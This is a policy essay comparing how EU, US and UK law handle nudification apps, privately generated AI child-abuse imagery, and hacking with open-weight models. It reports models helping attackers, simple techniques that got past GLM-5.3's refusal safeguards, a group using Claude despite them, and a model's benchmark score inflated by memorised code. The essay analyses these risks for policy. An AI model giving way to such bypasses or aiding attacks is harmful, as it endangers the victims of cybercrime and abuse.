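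The American law has some practical advantages. It applies whether the offender acted for commercial or personal reasons, and whether the picture came from an app, a website or a model on a gaming computer. Publication also leaves evidence, and the victim may complain. Shultz and colleagues point out that the EU sets no fixed deadline for removing such pictures, even after the new ban.

But by the time anyone can send a request, the picture is already online, and the victim has to find it first. Shultz and colleagues make this one of their main complaints about the European rules on platforms. Forty-eight hours is also long enough for a whole school to see the picture. The European ban tries to stop the picture from being made. The two approaches would work better together than either does alone, because an operator who supplies the tool but publishes nothing does not commit the American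 publication offence, and someone in Europe who posts a picture made at home may not have broken the AI Act.

### A private person at home

The European ban appears not to cover purely private users. Article 5(1a) prohibits use only when "the deployer" has the forbidden purpose, and the Act does not count purely private users as deployers. The recitals also refer only to deployers. On the plain wording, someone who undresses a photograph of a neighbour on a gaming computer and shows it to nobody does not violate the AI Act. News reports have described the ban more broadly. Stanciuc writes that it includes anyone who uses an app for nudification, and Alexandersson says that it applies to private individuals.

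One argument for a broader reading is that abusing another person is never a purely personal activity, especially where national law makes it a crime. In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice decided that putting information about other people on a public website was not a purely personal activity, and it might take the same view of posting fake nudes. The exemption also protects only deployers, and a person who builds a nudification tool for their own use might count as its provider, as the Hamburg firm does with its ranking system. But a provider must act under their own name or trademark, which does not easily describe a hobbyist working alone.

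Even if a court accepted one of these arguments, a market surveillance authority would be a strange body to enforce it, because such authorities inspect products and companies. The police handle cases against individuals, and the recitals confirm that the ban does not prevent criminal prosecution or private claims by victims.

European criminal law also mostly applies only once a deepfake is published. A 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise creating and then publishing a sexually explicit deepfake, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Italy's offence, introduced in 2025, carries one to five years in prison for distributing harmful deepfakes, but doesn't cover making them. Member states may go further than the directive, and Verseck (2026) reports in *Verbot von KI für Nacktbilder* that Germany wants to punish perpetrators in addition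 to the EU's rules for AI systems. Britain's 2025 law goes further than the directive by making it an offence to create an intimate picture of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it.

The British offence clearly applies to private local use, but such use is hard to detect because the person depicted does not know the picture exists and no company has a record of it. The police will usually learn of the picture because its maker showed it to someone or because they searched the computer for another reason. The law is still useful in those cases, since prosecutors don't have to prove who published the picture, and it may discourage people who had not thought of making such pictures as a crime.

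The ban on services probably does more to reduce private misuse than any threat of punishment for users. A 14-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate currently needs only a phone and a few minutes. Without the apps and websites, they would need suitable hardware, image software and the right LoRA, and many would give up. Someone determined would still manage it, and hardware is becoming less of an obstacle because some phones can already run small image models offline.

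## Child abuse images made on a private computer

Laws that regulate the use of AI models are about the hardest to enforce against someone who makes sexual images of children with a downloaded model, on their own computer, and shows them to nobody. No company sees the activity, and if the images depict no real child, there is no victim to complain. Almost nobody argues that governments should therefore ignore it, but American and British law treat it in nearly opposite ways, and enforcement in both countries depends on the offender making a mistake.

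### How Steven Anderegg came to notice

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. The user had apparently sent sexual images of minors to a child's account and said in the chat that he had made them with Stable Diffusion. According to *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion, investigators linked the account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home and devices. They allege that he ran a modified copy of the model on his own laptop. The Independent reports that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them abuse images.

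Federal prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing, possessing and distributing obscene images of minors, and with sending them to a child under 16. They concede that none of the images in the charges shows an actual child.

The investigation began with the Instagram message. If Anderegg had kept the images to himself, Meta would have had nothing to report and the police would have had no grounds for a search warrant.

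### Why the possession charge failed

In February 2025 the trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and let the other three stand. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court decided that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. Obscenity is one of the few kinds of speech that the First Amendment does not protect, so the government may still ban its sale.

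That rule has an exception for photographs and films of real children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Supreme Court let states punish people who keep such images at home, because the images record a child's abuse and because demand for them encourages more abuse. Anderegg's case therefore depended on whether AI images of children who do not exist should count as ordinary obscenity or as abuse images.

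*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) had largely settled this. Congress had banned computer-generated images that appeared to show minors in sexual situations, even if the images were not obscene. The Supreme Court struck the ban down because making such images does not involve abusing a child. It also rejected four other arguments for the ban, all of which the government repeated against Anderegg.

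| Argument for a ban | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 | What is different now |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders use the images to groom children | The state cannot ban speech for adults because children might see it | The images look real |
| The images encourage abuse | The government had shown only a remote connection | Research is still inconclusive |
| A ban would shrink the market for real abuse images | If fakes were just as good, they would replace the real ones | Some offenders train models on real abuse images |
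| Fakes make it hard to prove that a child is real | The state cannot suppress lawful speech to get at unlawful speech | Fakes can be virtually indistinguishable from photographs |

The appeals court upheld Peterson's decision on 25 August 2026. The three judges were unanimous, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* by PACT, a child-protection group. They admitted to misgivings, but a lower court cannot overrule the Supreme Court. In the full opinion, available in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), they observed that the government had repeated its old arguments without offering the stronger evidence that the Supreme Court had invited in its 2002 decision.

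Such evidence may be hard to find. The judges cite a 2021 federal study in which 43.9% of people sentenced for possessing abuse images had also engaged in aggravating conduct. The figure is worrying, but it covers only people who were caught and doesn't show that the images caused the conduct. An earlier report by the same body found that most research did not support a causal link when other risk factors were absent.

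The government also made an argument that would have mattered for open weights generally. Federal power over crime often depends on interstate commerce, and prosecutors planned to show that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet and that his laptop had crossed state lines. The court replied that they were still trying to punish possession at home. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too.

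#### What American prosecutors can still do

The ruling covers only obscene images that depict no real child and that someone keeps at home, and it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Sending the images to anyone remains a crime. Receiving them can be one too. CounselStack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* reproduces another appeals court's decision rejecting the argument that obscene drawings of children are protected because the children are fictional. The ruling also doesn't cover altered pictures of real children, which the 2002 decision expressly did not rule on.

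Anderegg still faces the production charge, which could matter more than the possession charge he defeated. Anyone who generates an image at home has made it as well as kept it, so if courts let prosecutors punish the making, the protection for possession will be of little use to people who run their own models. Defence lawyers will presumably argue that a right to keep an image means little if creating it in the same room is a crime. The appeals court did not have to decide whether making an image at home can be punished.

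In a separate opinion, two of the three judges asked the Supreme Court for guidance. They pointed out that researchers had found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset used to train image models. If training creates demand for real images, the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply after all, but the government hadn't made this argument. *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* (Calvert, 2026) also calls for the Supreme Court to clarify the law.

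### Britain's ban on the tool

In Britain the images are illegal wherever someone keeps them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), creating, possessing or distributing child abuse images is already a crime, even if AI made them. The law covers "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs whether or not they are, so prosecutors don't have to prove that a real child exists. Police still have to try to find out whether one does, because that child may need help.

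Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it a crime to build or modify something for producing child abuse images, or for helping to produce them, and to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", which is broad enough to cover a file of weights or a LoRA. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

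Someone who was sent the file without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone who can prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what the file was also has a defence. Internet companies that store users' files are not liable if they did not know about the file and promptly removed it once they found out. The government can also authorise organisations to hold such models for testing.

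The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of it takes effect only when ministers set a date. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, notes that only certain provisions began on 29 June. In late August the official text of section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, was still marked as prospective. Ministers may have brought it into force since.

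#### From regulating use to regulating the model

This offence applies before anyone has made an image. Perault's comparison with hammers no longer fits, because Parliament has banned a type of tool. Calling possession a form of use would make the term "use-based law" meaningless, because it would then also cover a ban on possessing Kimi K3.

The factsheet gives practical reasons for going this far. Offenders fine-tune ordinary models on large collections of abuse images, or on pictures of one particular child, and some sell the results for considerable profit. Investigators found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Before the new offence, a person could legally hold and sell such a model in Britain if its files contained no illegal images. 5Rights, a children's rights organisation that campaigned on the issue, welcomed the law as closing dangerous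 loopholes.

The ban is relatively easy to justify because these models have hardly any lawful use. The government says it will not criminalise AI developers, and Stable Diffusion as originally released should fall outside the offence, since nobody made it to produce child abuse images. A model adapted for adult pornography is a harder case. Its maker can claim a lawful purpose, so prosecutors would need other evidence of what it was for, such as messages or training data.

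The test also differs from the one-third rule in the EU's guidelines, which doesn't cover small modifications. Under the British offence, a fine-tune that took minutes can be illegal if it has the forbidden purpose. Purpose is a better measure of danger, at least for this harm, but someone has to examine the file to work out what it is for.

### Where the AI Act stands

Article 5(1)(bb) of the EU's AI Act falls between the American and British positions. It restricts the supply and use of AI systems in the same way as the ban on nudification services, but it applies regardless of consent and even if the picture doesn't show an identifiable person. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* lists it among the provisions that began to apply on 2 December 2026.

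The provision is stricter on developers than Britain's new offence, because it covers general image systems that lack adequate safeguards, while the British offence covers only things made or adapted to create abuse images. It is more lenient on individuals, because it does not forbid anyone to possess a model, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely private users. The recitals in the official text on EUR-Lex allow testers to generate the material to check whether a system complies.

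Whether a private user commits a crime depends on national law. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to punish possession of abuse images, but it lets them exempt realistic images of non-existent children that a person makes and keeps solely for private use. The exemption applies only if no real abuse images were used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. Images from a model trained on real abuse images would probably not qualify, though it can be difficult to prove what a model was trained on.

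| Conduct | United States, after *Anderegg* | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping an obscene AI image at home that shows no real child | Protected in three states | Depends on the member state | Crime |
| Sending it to someone | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Keeping a model adapted to make such images | Not covered by the statute in *Anderegg* | Not covered by the AI Act | Crime once section 72 is in force |
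| Selling a general image system without safeguards | Not covered by the statute in *Anderegg* | Banned if such images are a foreseeable result | Not covered by section 72 |

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepts that the EU's new bans are meant to address real harms, but criticizes lawmakers for rushing them and bypassing the AI Act's procedure for updating its list of prohibited practices. It also points out that European companies can still export AI systems that are prohibited in the EU.

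### How police find offenders

Most detection depends on an image passing through a company's service. The Eastern District of Wisconsin's *United States of America v. Peter Braun* describes hash matching, the method that Microsoft and Google use. Software turns each file into a short string of characters and compares it with the strings for known abuse images. The method is cheap to run and makes few mistakes, but it finds only images that somebody has already identified, so it misses those a model has just generated.

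Companies can catch some new images in other ways, such as when a user reports a message, as may have happened with Anderegg. American law requires companies to report apparent abuse images that they discover. Britain recently introduced a similar duty. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety* explains that certain services must now register with the National Crime Agency and report what they detect. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that the communications regulator has extended hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

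Online storage can also expose someone who doesn't share the images. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June* (2026) summarises the case of Adam Blocker, whose stored files Dropbox had reported. Blocker argued that the company had in effect carried out a government search without a warrant. The court was sceptical. If it had agreed, the police could have lost one of their main sources of leads.

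Undercover officers and informants find other offenders. Hugh Nelson offered to make images for an undercover officer in a chatroom, and a British court sentenced him to 18 years in 2024. In Operation Cumberland, which Europol announced in February 2025, police in 19 countries arrested 25 people after Danish officers found a man running a paid website for AI-generated abuse images. The site's customers were easier to identify than private users would have been, because they had accounts and had paid.

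Police also find images on devices seized for other reasons. At the British border, a scanner can check a phone for known abuse images in about 15 seconds. The factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports that 70% of the 44 devices that officers examined in trials produced useful intelligence. Officers probably did not choose the travellers at random, so this figure is a poor guide to travellers in general. The factsheet also states that the scanner misses images not yet in the police database. It would therefore miss a collection that its owner had generated at home. Officers could still find the collection if the device also held known images or the owner refused to unlock it, because they can then seize the device for a full examination.

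A person who generates images on their own computer and never shares them avoids nearly all of this. Downloading a general image model is lawful and common, so the download is little evidence of a crime. The remaining evidence is on the person's own disk, which the police will see only if something else gives them a reason to look. A relative or a repair shop might find the images by chance. If the certainty of being caught deters crime better than the severity of punishment does, the British five-year maximum sentence probably deters such a person less than it appears to.

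Possession offences are still worth having. Like Britain's offence of creating intimate pictures of adults, they allow charges when police find the images on a computer seized in another investigation. They also give people who want help a reason to seek it.

### What the figures count

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images online and has them removed, assessed more than 15,000 AI-generated images and videos over 2024 and 2025. It identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. The IWF found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

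These numbers measure what analysts found online. They may rise because offenders make or share more images, or because analysts search harder. They can't show how many images offenders generate but never share, since those images don't reach the places where the IWF looks.

Prosecution figures are even less helpful, because the British government published its case for the new offence without any count of prosecutions over AI images. Such a count would be hard to compile because the existing offences treat these images like photographs. For online child sexual abuse as a whole, the National Crime Agency and the police were making about 800 arrests a month in 2024, or about 9,600 a year. The factsheet puts the number of people in the country with a sexual interest in children at up to 840,000. Many of them may never commit an offence, so dividing one figure by the other does not give an offender's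 chance of being caught. But the figures suggest that the police have plenty of cases without searching for people who leave no trace.

### Searching everyone's computer

A government could in principle require every computer to check its own files for abuse images, but this would mean searching millions of homes without any suspicion. In *Stanley*, the Supreme Court said that a state has "no business" telling people what they may read or watch in their own homes. Even if that principle doesn't cover abuse images, the scanner is a concern because it has to look at everybody's files to find them. A later government could also add other material to what the scanner looks for.

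Apple came closest to scanning private devices for abuse images. In 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs for known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected, and the company abandoned the plan the following year. Even that system would have missed newly generated images and anything a user did not upload.

A scanner that looks for new images has to judge what each picture shows, and it makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 30 million home computers and one in 2,000 contains AI-generated abuse images. A scanner that finds 90% of these 15,000 computers would correctly flag 13,500. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it would flag about 30,000 innocent households, more than twice as many. Each of them could face a police visit over holiday or medical photographs.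 In 2021, for example, Google's software flagged pictures that a father in San Francisco had taken for his son's doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not give him his account back.

The scanner would also miss the people it was meant to catch, because anyone able to install and modify an image model can probably install an operating system without a scanner. The burden would therefore fall mostly on people who do not make such images.

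### Duties before release

People who object to searches of private homes but still want to prevent these images can put the duty on developers. A developer can remove abuse images from the training data, test whether the model still produces them, and withhold the model if it does. This duty would fall on a few dozen companies. Removing the images also protects the children in them, whose photographs would otherwise be used for training. Britain's power to authorise testing could help developers who would otherwise risk prosecution for checking their own models.

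The argument is persuasive for future models, but a duty on developers cannot change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have been downloading since 2022. Clean training data also doesn't fully solve the problem, because offenders can fine-tune a model on abuse images they already possess. It does make abuse images harder to make, and it forces offenders to hold material that is illegal even in an American home. Like any control on release, the duty binds only developers within a government's reach.

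This is awkward for supporters of use-based law. Their approach can punish private users who make a mistake and get caught, but going further means either monitoring people's computers or controlling models before release. Howard and Perault wanted to avoid controls on development altogether.

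## Criminal hackers with open-weight models

Breaking into a computer, stealing its data and extorting its owner are crimes in almost every country, with or without AI. Many countries also punish people who make or supply tools for these offences. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, calls for such a rule, and Britain has one in section 3A of its Computer Misuse Act. These rules don't affect Moonshot's Kimi K3, because nobody designed it to break into networks. But someone who fine-tunes a model for hacking and sells it to criminals may already be violating these rules.

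That leaves laws on AI use with few new acts to forbid. A legislature could lengthen sentences for hackers who use AI, but longer sentences do little to deter offenders who don't expect to be caught. Legal duties for companies that host models or rent out servers could achieve more, if attackers depend on those companies.

### Attacks that used open models

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that emails to Ukrainian officials contained malware called LameHug. The malware sent requests to an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which wrote the commands for collecting information from the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in advance, so the model probably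 added little. Although the attackers could have run a model of that size on a gaming graphics card, they used it through Hugging Face's hosted service, so a company could have cut them off.

Other criminals sell access to models. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined chatbots sold on a criminal forum under the name WormGPT. The chatbots wrote scam emails and malicious code on request. Cato traced one to Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and another to Grok, which xAI hosts.

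The largest claim comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm. According to OODA Loop's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The firm could not always identify the model, but it says DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise. *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, also mentions Claude Code and ChatGPT, so the increase can't be attributed to open models alone. The groups might also have attacked more often anyway.

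PromptLock, by contrast, was a research prototype that never had a victim. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware powered by AI, a program that used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to write its scripts. Researchers at New York University had written the program and uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks suspicious files, while testing it. PromptLock is good evidence that ransomware can use a small open model without contacting the model's developer, but it is no evidence that criminals were doing so.

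Several better-documented attacks involved closed models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google warns attackers are wiring AI directly into live cyberattacks* (2026), Google found malware that called Google's Gemini models while running. Lawfare describes an attacker with little apparent skill who gave Claude vague instructions and left it to find exposed services, write exploit code and collect data. Closed models may appear more often in such reports because their providers keep records. Nobody has comparable records for a copy of DeepSeek on a private server, so the few known cases involving open models are weak evidence of how much hackers use them.

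### The claim that GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at building cyberattacks that the company gave it only to selected defenders. Two months later the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, and news outlets soon ran headlines calling the two models equal. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, bases this claim on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and on tests by the security company Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 scored in roughly the same range as Claude at finding particular kinds of software flaws.

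An attacker who finds a flaw must still write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner never intended. Epoch AI concluded from public benchmarks that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, which Semgrep's comparison did not cover. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) therefore accepts a narrow claim about security analysis but rejects general parity.

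Government evaluators tested the second ability directly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model far behind Mythos Preview and about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), then tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still fell well short of the best American models.

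By December, an open-weight model had caught up with a Mythos model, though not with Anthropic's best model. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3's successor with a closed model that was at the frontier in June. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the scores on one of three new simulated networks.

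| Open model (2026) | Test | Open model's result | Closed models' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | Exploits for 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, share of milestones reached | 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| GLM-5.2, June | 285 hacking puzzles, share solved | 39.3% | Mythos Preview: 65.6% |
| Kimi K3, July | Exploits for the same 41 flaws that let an attacker run any code | 0 | Best models: 20 on average |
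| Kimi K3, July | Attack on a simulated company network, 32 steps | Step 17 on average; finished 1 run in 10 | Best models: step 28.5 on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Attack on a new simulated network with better defences | Finished 3 runs in 10 | Mythos 5: finished 2 runs in 10 |

Three successes in ten runs against two in ten is effectively a tie. Neither model finished the hardest network. The older 32-step network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there shows only that a model can attack small, weakly defended companies once someone has given it a way in. The new networks are more realistic, with patched machines and real-time antivirus software. K3.1 Pro got around these measures in some runs.

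The security company Irregular tested another open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model completed three of them at least once, Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In a separate test, the model had to find flaws in open-source software. Code it had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so its score may overstate how well it would find flaws in unfamiliar programs.

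UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute thinks this gap has broadly held since. Epoch AI's estimate, which Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. The lag gives companies time to repair their software, but it doesn't predict when attacks will come. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the costs and benefits of releasing weights, distinguishes the lag between models from the time attackers take to switch and from the number of attacks.

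#### Safeguards on the published weights

GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, announced in August that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the controls 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that all failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly criminal purpose, but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no such purpose.

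Moonshot tried a different method for K3.1 Pro and cut hacking data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). This is closer to the recommendation in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) to control particular dangerous abilities instead of entire models. Restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. But the model matched Mythos 5 and refused none of UK AISI's tasks, so either Moonshot cut too little or general programming ability is enough for much of hacking.

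### What attackers escape by leaving a hosted service

Anthropic's threat reports show what a provider can do about hackers on its own service. In August 2025 it reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a new detection tool and gave technical details to the authorities. That November it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 targets to a Chinese state group. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

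OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, or about two a month. That count includes propaganda campaigns and scams as well as hacking.

The published cases generally end in a ban and rarely mention an arrest. Companies choose which cases to publish, so the reports don't show how many attackers the companies miss. A banned customer can open another account under a false name. Anthropic stopped the extortionist only after 17 organisations had lost data. Monitoring by providers seems to interrupt attacks fairly often without getting many people punished.

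An attacker who switches to downloaded weights no longer risks these interruptions. Police also lose a source of evidence, since a provider may have payment details and a record of conversations that prove what the customer intended. The targets may lose the most. Anthropic could see 30 of them in the activity of a few accounts and warn organisations that might not have noticed anything, but nobody can send such a warning when the model runs on the attacker's own server.

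The attacker in Lawfare's account used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Lawfare, the same person could now get as much automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, running locally. If so, even unskilled attackers no longer need to use a model hosted by a company that might report them.

### Why so few hackers are in prison

In 2018 the American think tank Third Way compared arrests with the incidents that victims had reported to the FBI and found about three arrests for every 1,000 incidents. It put the true rate closer to one in 2,000 after allowing for victims who never report. In England and Wales, the official crime survey has recently counted around a million incidents of computer misuse a year, while the courts typically convict fewer than 100 people a year under the Computer Misuse Act. The comparison is a little unfair because the survey includes minor virus infections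 and prosecutors often charge hackers with fraud instead. Still, someone considering such a crime could reasonably expect to avoid punishment.

Offenders are hard to identify. They route their attacks through other people's computers and take payment in cryptocurrency, and the evidence may sit on servers in several countries, each with its own procedure for handing it over. Local police have little reason to spend months on one victim's loss when the suspect is probably abroad.

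Identifying a hacker may not lead to an arrest. In May 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, with running the ransomware group LockBit, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. The police sometimes catch Russian hackers on holiday abroad. They arrested Roman Seleznev, who stole payment card data, in the Maldives in 2014. An American court sentenced him to 27 years in prison, but in August 2024 the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange.

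Some states employ hackers to steal for them, and these hackers have no reason to fear their own country's police. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

#### The expected penalty

To apply Becker's condition to a typical fraud, suppose that a fraudster gains $19,372, the FBI's average loss for 2024 among complaints that involved a loss. Suppose also that an arrest always leads to punishment, and that several years in prison are as bad for the fraudster as losing $1 million.

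| | 0.3% chance of arrest per fraud | 0.05% chance of arrest per fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one fraud | $19,372 | $19,372 |
| Expected penalty for one fraud | $3,000 | $500 |
| Gain from 100 frauds | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |
| Chance of arrest at some point in 100 frauds | 26% | 5% |
| Expected penalty for 100 frauds | $260,000 | $49,000 |

To make the average fraud unprofitable, the police would have to arrest someone for about 1.9% of frauds, over six times the higher rate and nearly 40 times the lower one. Some of the assumptions make this figure too low, since suspects can go free after arrest, and others make it too high, since criminals share their takings and lose part of them to money launderers. At the higher rate, a career criminal runs a considerable risk, but the income is many times larger than the expected penalty.

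AI could weaken the threat further even if it doesn't help hackers hide. If hackers carry out twice as many attacks and the police make the same number of arrests, the chance of arrest per attack falls by half, and the higher figure for one fraud would drop from $3,000 to $1,500.

### Defenders with the same models

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders can download the models too. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July break-in is the best-known example, and benchmark results suggest it wasn't a fluke. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 19 open and seven closed models on multi-step threat-intelligence work. When the models had enough turns to finish, the best open ones matched the best closed ones, and one did so at a small fraction of the cost.

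*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a warning about strict access rules. Saxe complains in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers got a nearly equal model for free while most defenders had no access to Mythos.

The selected defenders with access found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is good evidence for giving defenders a powerful model early, but a developer can do that only while it controls access, because publishing the weights gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time.

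After defenders find a flaw, someone also has to write a fix and thousands of organisations have to install it, while an attacker needs only one that hasn't. In October 2026 so many serious flaws became public at once that people in cybersecurity called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the cyber risks of AI began to materialise that month, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that emergency responders were under strain. Lambert, a researcher who has long supported open models, sees the strain partly as a sign that the system is working. He expects the number of newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off.

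The evidence shows that open models are useful for defence, but not whether defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A government can help defenders by requiring hospitals, power companies and other essential services to install security updates quickly. The EU already imposes general security duties on such organisations. Such rules work regardless of which model an attacker uses or where the attacker lives.

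### Regulating rented computers

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes the memory of 24 of the largest gaming graphics cards. Most criminals who want to run the model, like most users of K3, will therefore rent a server from a company that the law can regulate.

The price of an attack won't stop criminal hackers. UK AISI estimated that one long attack on its 32-step network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities would be a greater obstacle, and it would disrupt honest companies less than the bans on business use that American officials have considered. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it had not adopted the rule when the Biden administration left office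 a year later.

Identity checks help mainly after an attack, when investigators trace it to a rented machine and ask who paid for it. If they doubled the chance of arrest, the expected penalty for a single fraud in the example above would rise from $3,000 to $6,000, which is still less than a third of the gain. The rules would do more if they also required cloud companies to act on warnings and shut down servers that are attacking others, because that interrupts the attack without anyone having to find the attacker.

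Some hosts will never cooperate. In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Media Land, a Russian company that they accuse of renting servers to ransomware gangs. Saxe expects an underground market for access to open models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords. Hackers have also already found a way to avoid renting anything. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models other people have left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal passwords. In such a case, rental records lead investigators to another victim instead of the hacker.

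Controlling rented computers is also a temporary measure, because smaller models keep improving. The 32-billion-parameter model in LameHug needed no server, and if Lawfare is right about Qwen 3.6, the unskilled attacker it describes doesn't need one either.

### Attackers who would manage anyway

Skilled groups were breaking into banks and ministries long before open models could help, and they can buy exploits or write their own. They can also gain access to hosted models. The Chinese group in Anthropic's November 2025 report used Claude despite its safeguards. The Next Web reports that in May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find an unknown flaw and attack people with it, though its article describes the AI only as a frontier model. Open weights help such attackers avoid bans and work faster, but withholding one model's weights would probably not stop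 them.

The argument is weaker for people who could not have carried out an attack alone. In Lawfare's account, the model supplied much of the technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete its 32-step network. Kimi K3 completed it without human help in one of ten attempts. Even a low success rate is enough for someone who can try a hundred poorly protected companies.

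These newcomers are also the offenders punishment is most likely to affect, because they make mistakes and many live where the police can arrest them. In September 2025, British prosecutors charged two teenagers living in England over the 2024 attack on London's transport authority.

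## Biological attack and loss of control: harms too large to punish afterwards

The threat of punishment may still deter a teenage hacker who has a future to lose, but it does much less to prevent an attack that could kill thousands of people. Better policing would only partly change that.

Almost no company or individual could pay for such harm. In 2023 the US Department of Transportation valued a life at $13.2 million for judging what safer roads are worth. By that measure, an attack that killed 10,000 people would cause $132 billion of damage. Criminal punishment may not deter attackers who expect to die, and a conviction doesn't bring back the victims. In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect, Bruce Ivins, who worked at an army laboratory. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors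 could charge him.

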